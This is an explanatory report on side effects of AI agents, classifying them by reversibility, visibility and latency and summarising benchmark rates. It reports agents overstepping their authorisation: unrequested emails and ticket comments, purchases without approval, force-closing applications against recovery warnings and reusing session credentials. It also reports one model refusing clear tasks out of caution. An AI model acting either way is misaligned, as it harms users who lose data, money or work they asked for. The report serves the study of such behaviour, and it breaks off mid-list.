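# Agent side effects classified by reversibility, visibility and latency

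## What is a side effect of an agent, and which three properties distinguish one from another?

A side effect is a change an AI agent makes to the world beyond what its task asked for or authorised. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as using websites (a browsing agent) or operating a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard commands (a computer-use agent). Either kind can finish its job and still leave behind an unrequested subscription or an email in a stranger's inbox. For whoever has to check the agent's work, the most important properties of a side effect are its reversibility (whether anyone can undo it), visibility (whether the checker can see it) and latency (how long it takes to surface).

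OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the loop in which these agents run. The developer's software sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions (clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, or a request for a screenshot). The software executes them in order and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no further actions, and its remaining text is the final answer. For its newer model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write short scripts that operate the interface, so that one call can contain many actions. Either way, the model learns about its surroundings only from the screenshots and tool results it receives, and much can change that these don't show.

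These agents now spend money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa has built its payment network into ChatGPT, so the chatbot can complete purchases at potentially any merchant that takes Visa. The later ChatGPT Wallet requires a Face ID check for each purchase (Constantin, 2026). An early case shows why someone might want that check. A journalist at The Washington Post (2025) asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without anyone's approval.

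### The goal and the frame condition

An outcome check is a test, by a person or a program, of whether the agent achieved the requested result. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, the check is a small program that inspects the committed end state. Opening the right menu earns nothing, and for some tasks the agent must also press Save or Confirm before the change counts. *EgoUseBench* (2026) applies the same idea to websites, among them a shopping cart, and its test for success amounts to this condition:

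$$N(x_T) \in \{\, N(g) \mid g \in \mathcal{G} \,\}$$

Here $x_T$ is the state of the website when the agent stops, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of acceptable goal states, and $N$ reduces a state to the selected items, their quantities and the required fields. The run succeeds if its reduced state equals that of some acceptable goal. An extra item in the cart therefore makes the run fail, while a mistake that the agent corrects before the end does not affect the result. The method misses any side effect that $N$ leaves out. If $N$ covers only the cart, for example, it misses a mailing-list subscription that the agent started along the way.

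*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. Computer scientists who write program specifications call the first requirement the postcondition and the second the frame condition. The postcondition lists the records and values that must exist after the run. The frame condition is named after the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged, for which Abrich cites McCarthy and Hayes (1969) and Borgida and colleagues (1995). In one of Abrich's examples, an agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. If it sends one of the requests twice, it meets the postcondition, because everyone who owes money has received a request, but breaks the frame condition, because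 one coworker has received two.

A run must achieve the goal and also satisfy the frame condition. An agent that does nothing satisfies the frame condition without achieving the goal, while one that orders a shop's entire stock gets the one item on the list but also changes things it should have left alone.

Taken literally, though, the frame condition is too strict. Any online purchase lowers a bank balance, triggers a confirmation email and adds pages to the browser history, and no sensible user would complain. So somebody has to draw a boundary around the permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, draws it with sets of writes, a write being any action that changes stored data:

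$$CD(\tau) = \mathrm{set}(W(\tau)) \setminus (A_{explicit} \cup A_{implicit})$$

$W(\tau)$ is the set of successful writes in a run $\tau$. $A_{explicit}$ is the set of writes the user authorised, and $A_{implicit}$ is a small allowance for bookkeeping. Removing both from $W(\tau)$ leaves the "collateral damage" ($CD$), which is a side effect in the sense defined above. Each write is recorded with its tool, action, target and modified fields, so permission to move one meeting does not extend to the whole recurring series. For an ambiguous request, $A_{explicit}$ is empty because the agent should ask before writing anything. This boundary is the benchmark's default, which others can audit, and a more permissive user could reasonably draw it wider.

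### An order for a coffee grinder

To illustrate the three properties, suppose a user asks an agent to order a particular coffee grinder from an online shop and email the receipt to Dana, who keeps the household accounts. The agent does both. The user then checks the two places where the results should appear, the shop's order page and the sent-mail folder.

Along the way the agent also did six other things:

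- It left a newsletter box ticked at the checkout.
- It let the shop save the card in the user's account.
- It started a 30-day membership trial that renews for a fee.
- It gave the site permission to send browser notifications.
- It sent a second copy of the receipt to a different Dana, whose address the mail program suggested.
- It deleted older files from the downloads folder when it stored the receipt there.

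*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies agents' actions by what someone can recover afterwards, and the terms for reversibility used here largely follow it. A change is *restorable* if someone with the authority to do so can bring back the earlier state exactly, before outsiders have seen or acted on the change. It is *compensable* if a further action, such as a refund, can provide an acceptable substitute at a bounded cost. It is *irreversible* if no available action restores the earlier state or makes up for its loss. A side effect is *visible* if evidence of it appears where the person or program checking normally looks, and *hidden* if not. *Latency* is the time from the agent's action until its consequence first surfaces.

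| Side effect | Reversibility | Visibility | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscription | Restorable until the first mailing, then compensable | Hidden (newsletter settings) | Days, until the first mailing |
| Saved card | Restorable while nobody has charged it | Hidden (shop account) | Until a later charge, perhaps never |
| Membership trial | Restorable until it renews, then compensable if the shop gives refunds | Hidden (membership page) | 30 days, until the first fee |
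| Notification permission | Restorable | Hidden (browser settings) | Hours or days, until the first notification |
| Receipt to the wrong Dana | Irreversible once Dana has read it | Visible (sent-mail folder) | Minutes |
| Deleted files | Restorable while the trash or a backup holds them, then irreversible | Hidden (downloads folder) | Until someone needs one of the files |

Reversibility determines when a check must happen. The user who opens the sent-mail folder an hour later will notice the second copy at once but can do nothing about it, so only a check before sending would have helped. Visibility determines where to look. The trial appears clearly on the membership page but not on the order page. Latency determines whether to look again. Most people do check their card statement, but on the evening of the order it won't show the membership fee because the shop hasn't charged it yet.

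The example is invented, but its elements are common. In *Computer use*, OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, subscribes to notifications or confirms a payment. Explicit approval in the original request is enough for a browser permission prompt. The newsletter box fits this scheme badly because the agent never clicks it, so the agent could pause and ask only when it submits the whole order.

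### Where the properties come from

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, *AI Magazine*, 2021; preprint August 2020) lists seven properties of side effects, and its list is the most useful one here. The paper defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. The list predates language models that could operate a browser. Most of the paper's examples involve robots and vehicles, such as a self-driving car that soaks pedestrians by driving fast through a puddle, or a robot vacuum cleaner that smears animal mess through a house.

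| Property | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | How bad the effect is, from one that users can largely ignore to one that forces the operator to suspend the system |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Whether the agent, or someone from outside, can reverse or negate the impact |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Whether the agent can complete its task without causing the effect |
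| Frequency | Common or rare | How often the effect occurs, given the environment and the agent's plan |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Whether the effect always follows once its preconditions hold |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | How much of the effect, or of the conditions that trigger it, the agent perceives |
| Exclusivity | Prevents task completion or not | Whether the effect stops the agent from finishing its assigned task |

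Reversibility carries over almost directly. A broken vase is irreversible whatever the agent's skills, while marks on a wall are reversible because someone can repaint it, even if the robot cannot. Saisubramanian and colleagues use observability to mean what the agent perceives through its own sensors and its own representation of the world, but a reviewer needs to know what the person can see. The agent may have had the ticked newsletter box in its screenshot while the user never saw the checkout page. Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as a side effect. A robot may register the scratch it made on a wall without any information that scratches are unwelcome. People can likewise see a pre-ticked box without realising that it will have an unwanted effect.

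Exclusivity explains why outcome checks alone do little against side effects. The task in the grinder order is complete despite all six extras, and according to the paper, such effects are typically difficult to identify at design time. Of the ten methods it surveys for avoiding side effects, six address irreversible effects and four apply regardless of reversibility. Six of the ten assume that the agent can observe the effect. Latency is not among the seven properties.

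It does appear, in rough form, in a taxonomy for phone interfaces from Apple and the University of Washington. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2025) started from a draft with five headings: the user's intent, the impact on the interface, the impact on the user, reversibility and frequency. Twelve experts in language models, AI safety and interface understanding, all from one large technology company, took part in four one-hour workshops on the draft. They imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, considered which actions they would want to confirm first, and then revised the draft.

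The result has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones. Four general categories cover the user's intent and the impact on the interface, the user and other people. Two deal with undoing an action (reversibility and "roll back effects"). The remaining four are idempotency (what happens when someone repeats the action), statefulness (whether the effect depends on outside conditions), "execution verification" and "impact scope".

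The draft classified actions by the effort needed to reverse them, separating those a user can undo instantly, those that take several steps, and those that need outside intervention. The experts agreed that this was far too simple, so the final version also considers time limits, the stage of a process, and what a rollback leaves behind. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message only within, say, two minutes. Cancelling an order is easy before the parcel ships but means a return afterwards. A rollback can restore the initial state completely, leave traces such as the editing history of a shared document, or cause new effects such as a cancellation email. The grinder's membership trial is a time-limit case, and the order for the grinder itself is a stage case. Oddly, the example for the hardest class, "Irreversible Without External Actions", is a deleted account that customer service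 can restore. No reversibility class covers a change that nobody can reverse. Workshop participants did discuss information that recipients cannot "unsee", but it was filed under the impact on other users.

Execution verification is the closest category in this taxonomy to visibility. It separates actions whose outcome the user can confirm in the interface from actions that need confirmation from elsewhere. The example is a garden watering system switched off by phone. If the command fails, the owner may learn of it only from an unexpectedly high water bill. Strictly, execution verification concerns whether the *requested* change happened, which is the postcondition. Visibility concerns whether changes that nobody requested happened, which is harder to check because there is no particular result to look for.

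Impact scope loosely corresponds to latency. Its classes are immediate impact, "enduring or subtle" impact, and future impact. One participant had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and did not notice at first, although the change affected the whole course of learning. A screenshot of credit card details does no immediate harm but may do some later if it stays on the phone. The middle class mixes how long an effect lasts with how hard it is to detect, which a reviewer needs to separate. A saved card, for example, lasts for years but takes ten seconds to find in the account settings. Latency, as defined above, measures only the wait until the first consequence, while visibility covers detection. Zhang and colleagues found clear gaps in how reliably the models they tested could apply such categories.

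*Task Success Is Not Enough* calls a write "externally visible" when it reaches someone outside the user's workspace. That is better called an external effect, because it concerns who receives the change, whereas visibility concerns what the checker can see. The second receipt is external and visible, but if the agent had sent it from another account, it would still be external but hidden from the checker.

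### Severity is a separate question

None of the three properties measures how bad a side effect is. Waghmare and Sufi point out, for reversibility, that an action someone can compensate for may still cause serious harm, take up time, or affect people before the compensation arrives. They do not use their classes as a severity rating. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also records whether a write went beyond its authorisation but does not infer how much damage it did.

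Reversibility and severity are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the agent in the egg story, describes an early test on 100 everyday prompts, before any safeguards were in place. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, and OpenAI described the other five as "to some degree, irreversible or possibly severe", a phrase that combines the two properties. One of the five was a medication reminder with the wrong date, which takes seconds to correct if someone notices in time but could cause a missed dose if nobody does. Another was a wrong item in a food delivery, which is hard to take back once the food arrives but matters little to most people. Elsewhere, OpenAI gives a typo in a sent email as its example of a very minor mistake, even though no one can unsend the typo once the recipient has read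 it.

Some classifications deliberately combine reversibility and consequence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of action "by reversibility and consequence" on a single scale, from reading records, through contacting a customer and moving funds, to creating further agents. This may work well enough for a bank, where the irreversible payments and regulatory filings also tend to be the ones that matter. It suits household errands less well. Any scale that put irreversible effects first would rank the email to the wrong Dana above the deleted files. Yet the email revealed the price of a coffee grinder, while the downloads folder may have held the only copy of a signed lease, which could be restored until someone emptied the trash.

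## How often do agents cause side effects, and of which kinds?

The most direct measurement comes from SABENCH, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Each of 11 language models attempted each of 201 office tasks once. A program scores each run without using a language model. It extracts every successful write from the run's log and replays the writes in order on a copy of the starting data. It then checks separately whether the run reached the goal and whether any write falls outside what the user authorised.

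A run counts once, however many unauthorised writes it contains:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,CD(\tau_i) \neq \varnothing\,\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, and $CD(\tau_i)$ is the collateral damage in run $i$, as defined earlier. The bracket equals 1 if there is any collateral damage in run $i$ and 0 otherwise.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint email. The only authorised write is a reply to that email, but four of the 11 models also comment on an open support ticket about the same complaint. The comment counts as a side effect, even though many managers would welcome it, because the user did not ask for it and the reply did not need it.

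Of the 337 runs with an unauthorised write, 169 (7.6% of all runs) had an external effect. The other 168 affected only the user's workspace. The agent met the goal in 252 of the 337 runs, so 12.8% of successful runs contained an unauthorised write.

That last figure can mislead because it includes 45 tasks, out of 201, in which the request is ambiguous and the right response is to ask a question. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them passes the goal check automatically, and they account for 192 of the 252 runs. Without them, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) contained an unauthorised write. This is the better figure for a user who gave a clear instruction, saw that the agent had carried it out, and wonders whether it did anything else.

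### What raises the rate

Ambiguity matters most, with 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks making an unauthorised write, compared with 8.4% on other tasks. A typical ambiguous request is to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The models had explicit instructions to ask a short question rather than guess, but they often guessed anyway. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts even a lucky guess as an unauthorised write. That seems fair, since a lucky guess doesn't protect the user the next time.

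Linked records also appear to affect the rate, which was about 21% to 22% when the target belonged to a series or thread, or when related records sat in several tools, and 9% to 11% otherwise. But the explanation changes when the runs are split further using the benchmark's task counts. The last column below is calculated by subtracting the ambiguous runs from the totals.

| Where the target record sits | All tasks | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
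|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Within reach of outside recipients | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| In a series, thread or group of tickets | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Linked to records in other tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Linked records did not worsen results on clear requests. Nearly all of their effect comes from ambiguous requests, where they seem to make the ambiguity harder to notice. An agent opens an email thread, finds a message that fits the description and acts on it without noticing that a second message fits equally well. When the candidates appear together in a simple list, models usually ask which one the user means. The 76.1% figure is based on only eight tasks, so its exact value means little.

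When requests were clear, the rate was highest, at 11.0%, on tasks that could prompt the agent to do something extra, such as the ticket comment. It was 7.8% on tasks with a look-alike target and 6.5% on tasks where a change could spread, for example by sending new invitations to outside guests. Of 148 unauthorised writes on clear tasks, 103 were to a record that the user had not authorised the agent to change at all.

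The choice of model also makes a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised writes in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. Skill at the task doesn't explain this, since DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%) but made unauthorised writes at rates of 23.9% and 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's caution also led it to ask a question and leave the work undone on 17.3% of the clear tasks.

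To test the benchmark's line between authorised and unauthorised writes, three people who had not worked on it judged 106 writes without seeing its verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In all six disagreements, they allowed a write that the benchmark had flagged, so the benchmark errs on the strict side. A looser rule that allows any extra change to a record the agent was permitted to edit lowers the overall rate only to 13.3%.

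The more serious limit is that every task in SABENCH contains a trap. The 15.2% figure describes how models behave when a look-alike email or a tempting ticket is present, and nobody knows how often that happens in a real inbox. The figure also depends on the share of ambiguous requests, which is 22% in the benchmark. If that share were 5%, the overall figure for the same models would be about 10%.

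### An audit that found very few

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) found far lower rates. They tested agents on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (company records such as invoices). One kind of agent typed commands in a terminal, and another chose from a fixed menu of tools. The researchers' success checks covered only the requested result, so they then examined every request that could change data in the logs of 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 tool-menu runs.

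When a task only asks for information, any write is unrequested. Terminal agents wrote something in 9 of 465 such runs (1.9%) and tool-menu agents in 2 of 466 (0.4%). In the clearest case, the task was to read the access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one. Each agent type also had 200 runs in which the task was to create a single record. Terminal agents created a duplicate in two of these runs and tool-menu agents in none. One of the two duplicates passed the success check.

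All four models took part in both studies, so they cannot explain the contrast with SABENCH. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, those four made unauthorised writes in 9.7% of their runs on average. The tasks differ, though. Bechard and colleagues describe theirs as simple, with most needing only a handful of requests to one system and little exploration. Nobody planted a second record that fits the description, and an agent asked to look up a number has little reason to write anything.

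The audit also leaves out some side effects. Neither figure would include an agent that created the requested record and then edited an unrelated one. Both would also miss most of the scripts that tool-menu agents created on 12 ServiceNow tasks. These scripts ran on the platform's own server and reached data that no tool on the menu offered. Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more on harder tasks, where one change can set off others.

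So the two studies are compatible. Side effects look rare when the request is clear and the environment is simple, and become common when the agent has to work out which record the user meant. That distinction is more useful for judging the risk of a particular task than either study's overall rate.

### Browsing and desktop agents

Side effects are harder to measure for agents that work through a screen. Bechard and colleagues also ran web agents but left them out of the audit because the log doesn't distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu. Some benchmarks are designed to avoid side effects. *Odysseys* (2026) sends agents to live websites, so its tasks involve searching and comparing rather than completing purchases or submitting forms.

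Other studies look for side effects but include them in a broader score. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic checker that makes a separate pass over each run to look for side effects, since a list of criteria written beforehand can't foresee them all. A run with an unrequested purchase or sign-up is nearly always marked as a failure and counted together with runs that failed for other reasons. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), people answered questions about side effects for 1,302 runs of web agents, but the agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

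The closest figure to a side-effect rate for a commercial browsing agent may still be from OpenAI's early test of Operator, which made 13 errors on 100 prompts. Some of those errors were requested tasks done incorrectly rather than side effects.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Some of the tasks include checks for eight kinds of damage, among them leaked passwords, corrupted documents and weakened administrator settings. The paper describes individual cases but does not give rates. One agent published a software project with a secret key in one of its files. Another saw that the disk had about 398 MB left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and ended with no free space.

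The researchers did count certain kinds of behaviour in the logs of two models:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 (of 108 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.7 (of 108 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced an application to close | 11 | 12 |
| Edited an application's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| Reused login credentials from the session | 7 | 5 |

These figures are not side-effect rates as this report uses the term, because some of the changes may have served the task, and a user might have approved them if asked. Reusing a login does not necessarily change anything by itself. But forcing a program to close can lose unsaved work, and one agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice, an office suite, to close while ignoring its warnings about document recovery. The sixfold gap in the first row also suggests that one model's rate is little help in predicting another's.

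Nobody appears to have published a rate of side effects based on users' reports. Stories like the one about the $31 eggs show that a kind of side effect exists, but they don't include the number of orders that went well. They also leave out every effect that the user never noticed.

### From one call to a whole task

The largest sample of real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service other firms use to build agents on its models. A tool call is a single request by the model to do something, such as run a command or send a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call, and 0.8% of them (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

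This rate covers all irreversible actions, including requested ones. Most emails to customers, for example, are presumably emails the agent was supposed to send. The share of calls that were both irreversible and unrequested is unknown and could be much smaller.

For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. It also could not link calls into sessions, so Claude classified each call using only the context that came with it. A deletion may be reversible because of a backup that is missing from that context. Some of the calls were probably tests, in which no real customer received anything.

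The mix of work also affects the rate of irreversible calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo an edit from the version history. Sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding jobs with many small edits. If none of the software calls were irreversible, the rate for all other work would be about 1.6%, twice the overall rate.

Even 0.8% sounds reassuring until one considers how many calls a task takes. If each call has a chance $p$ of being irreversible, and the calls are independent of each other, the chance that a task with $n$ calls contains at least one is

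$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.008$, this gives $1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$ for a 100-call task. The other rows use the average task lengths from the studies above.

| Calls per task | Where that length occurs | Chance of at least one irreversible call |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Typical of the terminal agents in Bechard and colleagues | 9% |
| 30 | The first version of OSWorld | 21% |
| 100 | Round number for comparison | 55% |
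| 318 | *OSWorld 2.0*, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% |

The last row shows the effect of length and is not a forecast, because many calls in desktop work are clicks, key presses or waits. Waits made up 14% of the actions in *OSWorld 2.0* and are never irreversible.

Nor are the calls independent. An agent that answers customer email may make an irreversible call every few steps, while one that tidies up a program makes none all day. Suppose that one task in ten contains eight irreversible calls out of 100, and the other nine contain none. The average is still 0.8% per call, but only 10% of tasks are affected, not 55%. In general, for tasks of $n$ calls each, the average share fixes only a range:

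$$p \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(1,\, np)$$

For tasks of 100 calls, the share with at least one irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%. The lower end applies if the irreversible calls all fall in a few tasks that consist of nothing else, and the upper end if every affected task has exactly one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share is more likely below 55% than above it. Settling this would require a count by session, which Anthropic cannot reliably make for its API.

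A longer task also gives an agent more opportunities to make an unrequested write, but the risk is very uneven, with rates ranging from 7% to 76% in SABENCH. That benchmark stops each run after 16 steps, so its rates may understate the risk in longer tasks, but multiplying them up would repeat the mistake of assuming independence.

### The classes without a rate

None of these studies classifies side effects by reversibility. The closest substitute is the 7.6% of runs in *Task Success Is Not Enough* that had an external effect, because no one can undo an unauthorised email once an outsider has read it. Whether anyone can make up for it depends on what the email said. The most frequent unauthorised writes included email replies, ticket comments, cancelled meetings and new calendar entries. A user can delete a calendar entry in seconds, but a reply to the wrong customer may need an apology.

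There appears to be no general rate for hidden side effects, because the benchmark labels whether an effect is external but not whether it is visible. For example, a comment on a ticket is internal, but a user who checks only the sent-mail folder will not see it.

*AgentTell* (2026) examines one kind of hidden effect that a list of writes could miss. In its tests, a browsing agent learns something private on one website, which the user has told it not to disclose, and then does a task on another. The second site offers some options that reveal the secret and a general one that does not. For example, an agent that has read a medical letter might pick the category for that illness in a shop when the general category would have done. The shop can then infer the diagnosis, even though the agent has sent no message and changed no record.

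Delayed effects appear to have no measured rate either, and benchmarks as they are usually run can't measure one. Bechard and colleagues reset each system to its original state as soon as a task ended, and the replay in SABENCH stops at the agent's last write. If an agent in such a test started a 30-day trial, the log could show an unrequested sign-up, but the test would end before the first fee was due.

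## When can a side effect be undone?

Undoing a side effect may take one click, a cancellation fee or weeks of phone calls, and sometimes it is impossible. Classifying side effects only as reversible or irreversible hides these differences. A user can drag a misfiled email back in a second, but may have to wait for a support desk to reopen an account that the agent closed. Both actions are reversible, but only closing the account justifies much care beforehand.

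Waghmare and Sufi replace the split with five Reversibility Classes, numbered R0 to R4. Three are the restorable, compensable and irreversible classes described earlier. The other two are for actions with no effect and for effects that are hard to recover from. The examples below illustrate the classes with household errands. The last column shows how many tools belong to each class in a registry that Waghmare and Sufi compiled.

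| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading an order page | 333 (62.1%) |
| Restorable (R1) | A record of the earlier state, the power to write it back, and no outsider who has seen the change | Moving an email to the wrong folder | 31 (5.8%) |
| Compensable (R2) | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | 18 (3.4%) |
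| Hard to recover (R3) | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing an account that customer service can reopen | 39 (7.3%) |
| Irreversible (R4) | No action would be enough | Posting a private phone number on a public page | 115 (21.5%) |

The "hard to recover" class also includes every change to access rights, passwords, availability or physical objects, even if it is easy to reverse. The notification permission in the coffee-grinder order would therefore probably belong there, although the user can switch it off in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class combines two different ideas.

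A class describes one action in a particular setting and for a particular principal, the person or account whose ability to undo the action matters. It applies only if the action does what the agent requested, so it doesn't cover a malfunctioning tool. If an action has several effects, the hardest one to undo determines its class. Any action the system does not recognise counts as irreversible.

### A registry of 536 tools

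The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are irreversible and 31 (15%) are restorable. If agents used all the tools equally often, about one call in five would be irreversible, but in Anthropic's sample of real calls, 0.8% were irreversible.

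Part of this gap arises because the registry rates each tool by the broadest effect it can have, then applies rules that lower the class for narrower uses. A file-editing tool, for example, has no effect when the agent only asks for a preview. The rules have to identify a known safe form of the call, since a call with no obviously dangerous word in it may still be unsafe. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance, and their own reviewer rated many of the tools differently.

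MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching the outside world. These marks don't indicate whether an inverse action exists, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it remains available. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks into their classes, no combination mapped to the compensable class. A system that relies on the marks alone therefore can't distinguish a refundable booking from a non-refundable one.

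### What exact restoration requires

Restoring an earlier state exactly has three requirements:

1. Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can write that state back without help from another person.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first requirement. If an agent changes the delivery address on an order, the log will show the old address, but the user can't use it to redirect a parcel that has already left the warehouse.

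The first requirement is often the easiest to meet. A company that runs an agent can have its software copy a private file before the agent edits it, which makes the edit restorable. Under the Reversibility Classes, the company must specify what the software saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts, and if the copying fails, the action returns to its original class. A copy of a file cannot justify a lower class for a payment or a message.

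Because no backup can meet the third requirement, Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message. They treat incidental notifications differently. If an agent changes a calendar entry and the calendar automatically emails the guests, they judge the action by whether someone can restore the entry. They admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A reviewer should probably treat the emails as a separate side effect, because restoring the entry does not undo changes the guests have already made to their day.

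### Compensation comes from database research

Database researchers faced the same problem decades before language-model agents. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. If something fails halfway, the database restores the earlier values. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) distinguishes the actions a database can undo this way from "real" actions, such as a cash machine paying out notes, which it cannot.

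Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed a related difficulty in *Sagas* (1987). A transaction that runs for hours can block everyone else who needs the same records. They proposed dividing it into short transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that take effect one at a time, each with a compensating transaction $C_i$. Either the whole sequence completes, or the system runs the compensations for the finished steps in reverse order:

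$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

A compensating transaction does not have to return the database to its earlier state. If a transaction $T_i$ reserves a seat on a flight, its compensating transaction $C_i$ cancels the reservation by subtracting one from the number of reserved seats. It must not write back the old number, because that would erase any bookings other passengers made in the meantime.

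Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this work to language-model agents whose users change their minds during a task. They sort actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An action $a$ is reversible if it has an inverse $a^{-1}$ that cancels it exactly:

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}$$

Here $\mathrm{exec}$ means carrying out an action, and $\mathrm{id}$ means leaving everything as it was. Compensable means much the same as in the Reversibility Classes, except that the substitute has to be acceptable under the user's new instructions. Idempotent actions are supposed to change nothing, like R0, but their formula requires only that doing an action twice has the same result as doing it once. Subscribing to a newsletter meets that requirement, even though it changes something the first time.

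If a new instruction conflicts with an action the agent has already taken, the difficulty of adapting depends on the action's class. Adapting takes no extra work after an idempotent action and usually little after a reversible one. After a compensable action, some loss is unavoidable, and after an irreversible one, the agent can't satisfy the new instruction in full. These differences follow from the definitions of the classes. Once the action has happened, a more capable model does not reduce the work or loss, but better tools can, for example by offering a way to cancel, and so can a workflow that leaves the irreversible steps until last.

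Zhai and colleagues also calculate a reversibility ratio for each task, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that in a run of $n$ actions, at least $(1-\rho)n$ on average will have unavoidable costs, where $\rho$ is the ratio. This holds only if the agent uses the tools that are neither idempotent nor reversible at least in proportion to their number. An agent with one payment tool and one search tool has a ratio of 50%, but it may make forty searches before making a payment.

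The two classifications disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi call its disclosure irreversible. A correction can fix an email that gave the wrong time for dinner, but not one that revealed a diagnosis to a colleague, because what the colleague learned is true. An agent can't always tell which kind of mistake it is about to make, so before sending, it is better to treat email as irreversible by default. After sending, it is useful to treat the email as compensable, because the user is then more likely to consider whether a second message would help.

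### The newsletter, the email and the deleted files

The newsletter subscription in the coffee-grinder order changes a setting in the shop's records, which the user can switch back. It may also pass the user's email address, which the shop already had for the order, to a separate marketing company. Unsubscribing stops the mail but doesn't remove the address from that company's files. If the address is passed on, the rule about the hardest effect to undo makes the whole subscription irreversible, even though most people would consider it a minor nuisance.

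If an agent emails the receipt for a grinder to the wrong Dana, the user can ask Dana to delete it. Dana may agree, but will still know what the grinder cost. If the agent instead mistakenly tells Dana to pay for the grinder, a quick correction might be enough to undo the mistake.

The deleted files could belong to any of four classes, depending on what exists elsewhere:

| What still exists | Class of the deletion |
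|---|---|
| A copy in the trash, a backup or a version history that the user can open | Restorable |
| A source from which the user can get or make an acceptable replacement at a known cost | Compensable |
| A copy that only a service provider or a data-recovery firm can reach | Hard to recover |
| Nothing | Irreversible |

The agent performs the same action in every row. It may be unable to find out which row applies, and often the user doesn't know either. A downloads folder can easily contain files from all four rows, such as a manual still on the manufacturer's website and the only recording of a relative's voice. The agent should then treat the whole folder with the care the recording requires.

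### Testing whether undo works

Waghmare and Sufi tested several recovery methods on files, databases and browsers, using made-up data on local machines. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases another person then edited it too. The researchers compared three ways of removing the agent's edit:

- A whole-file rollback writes the saved original back over the current file.
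- A guarded rollback does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
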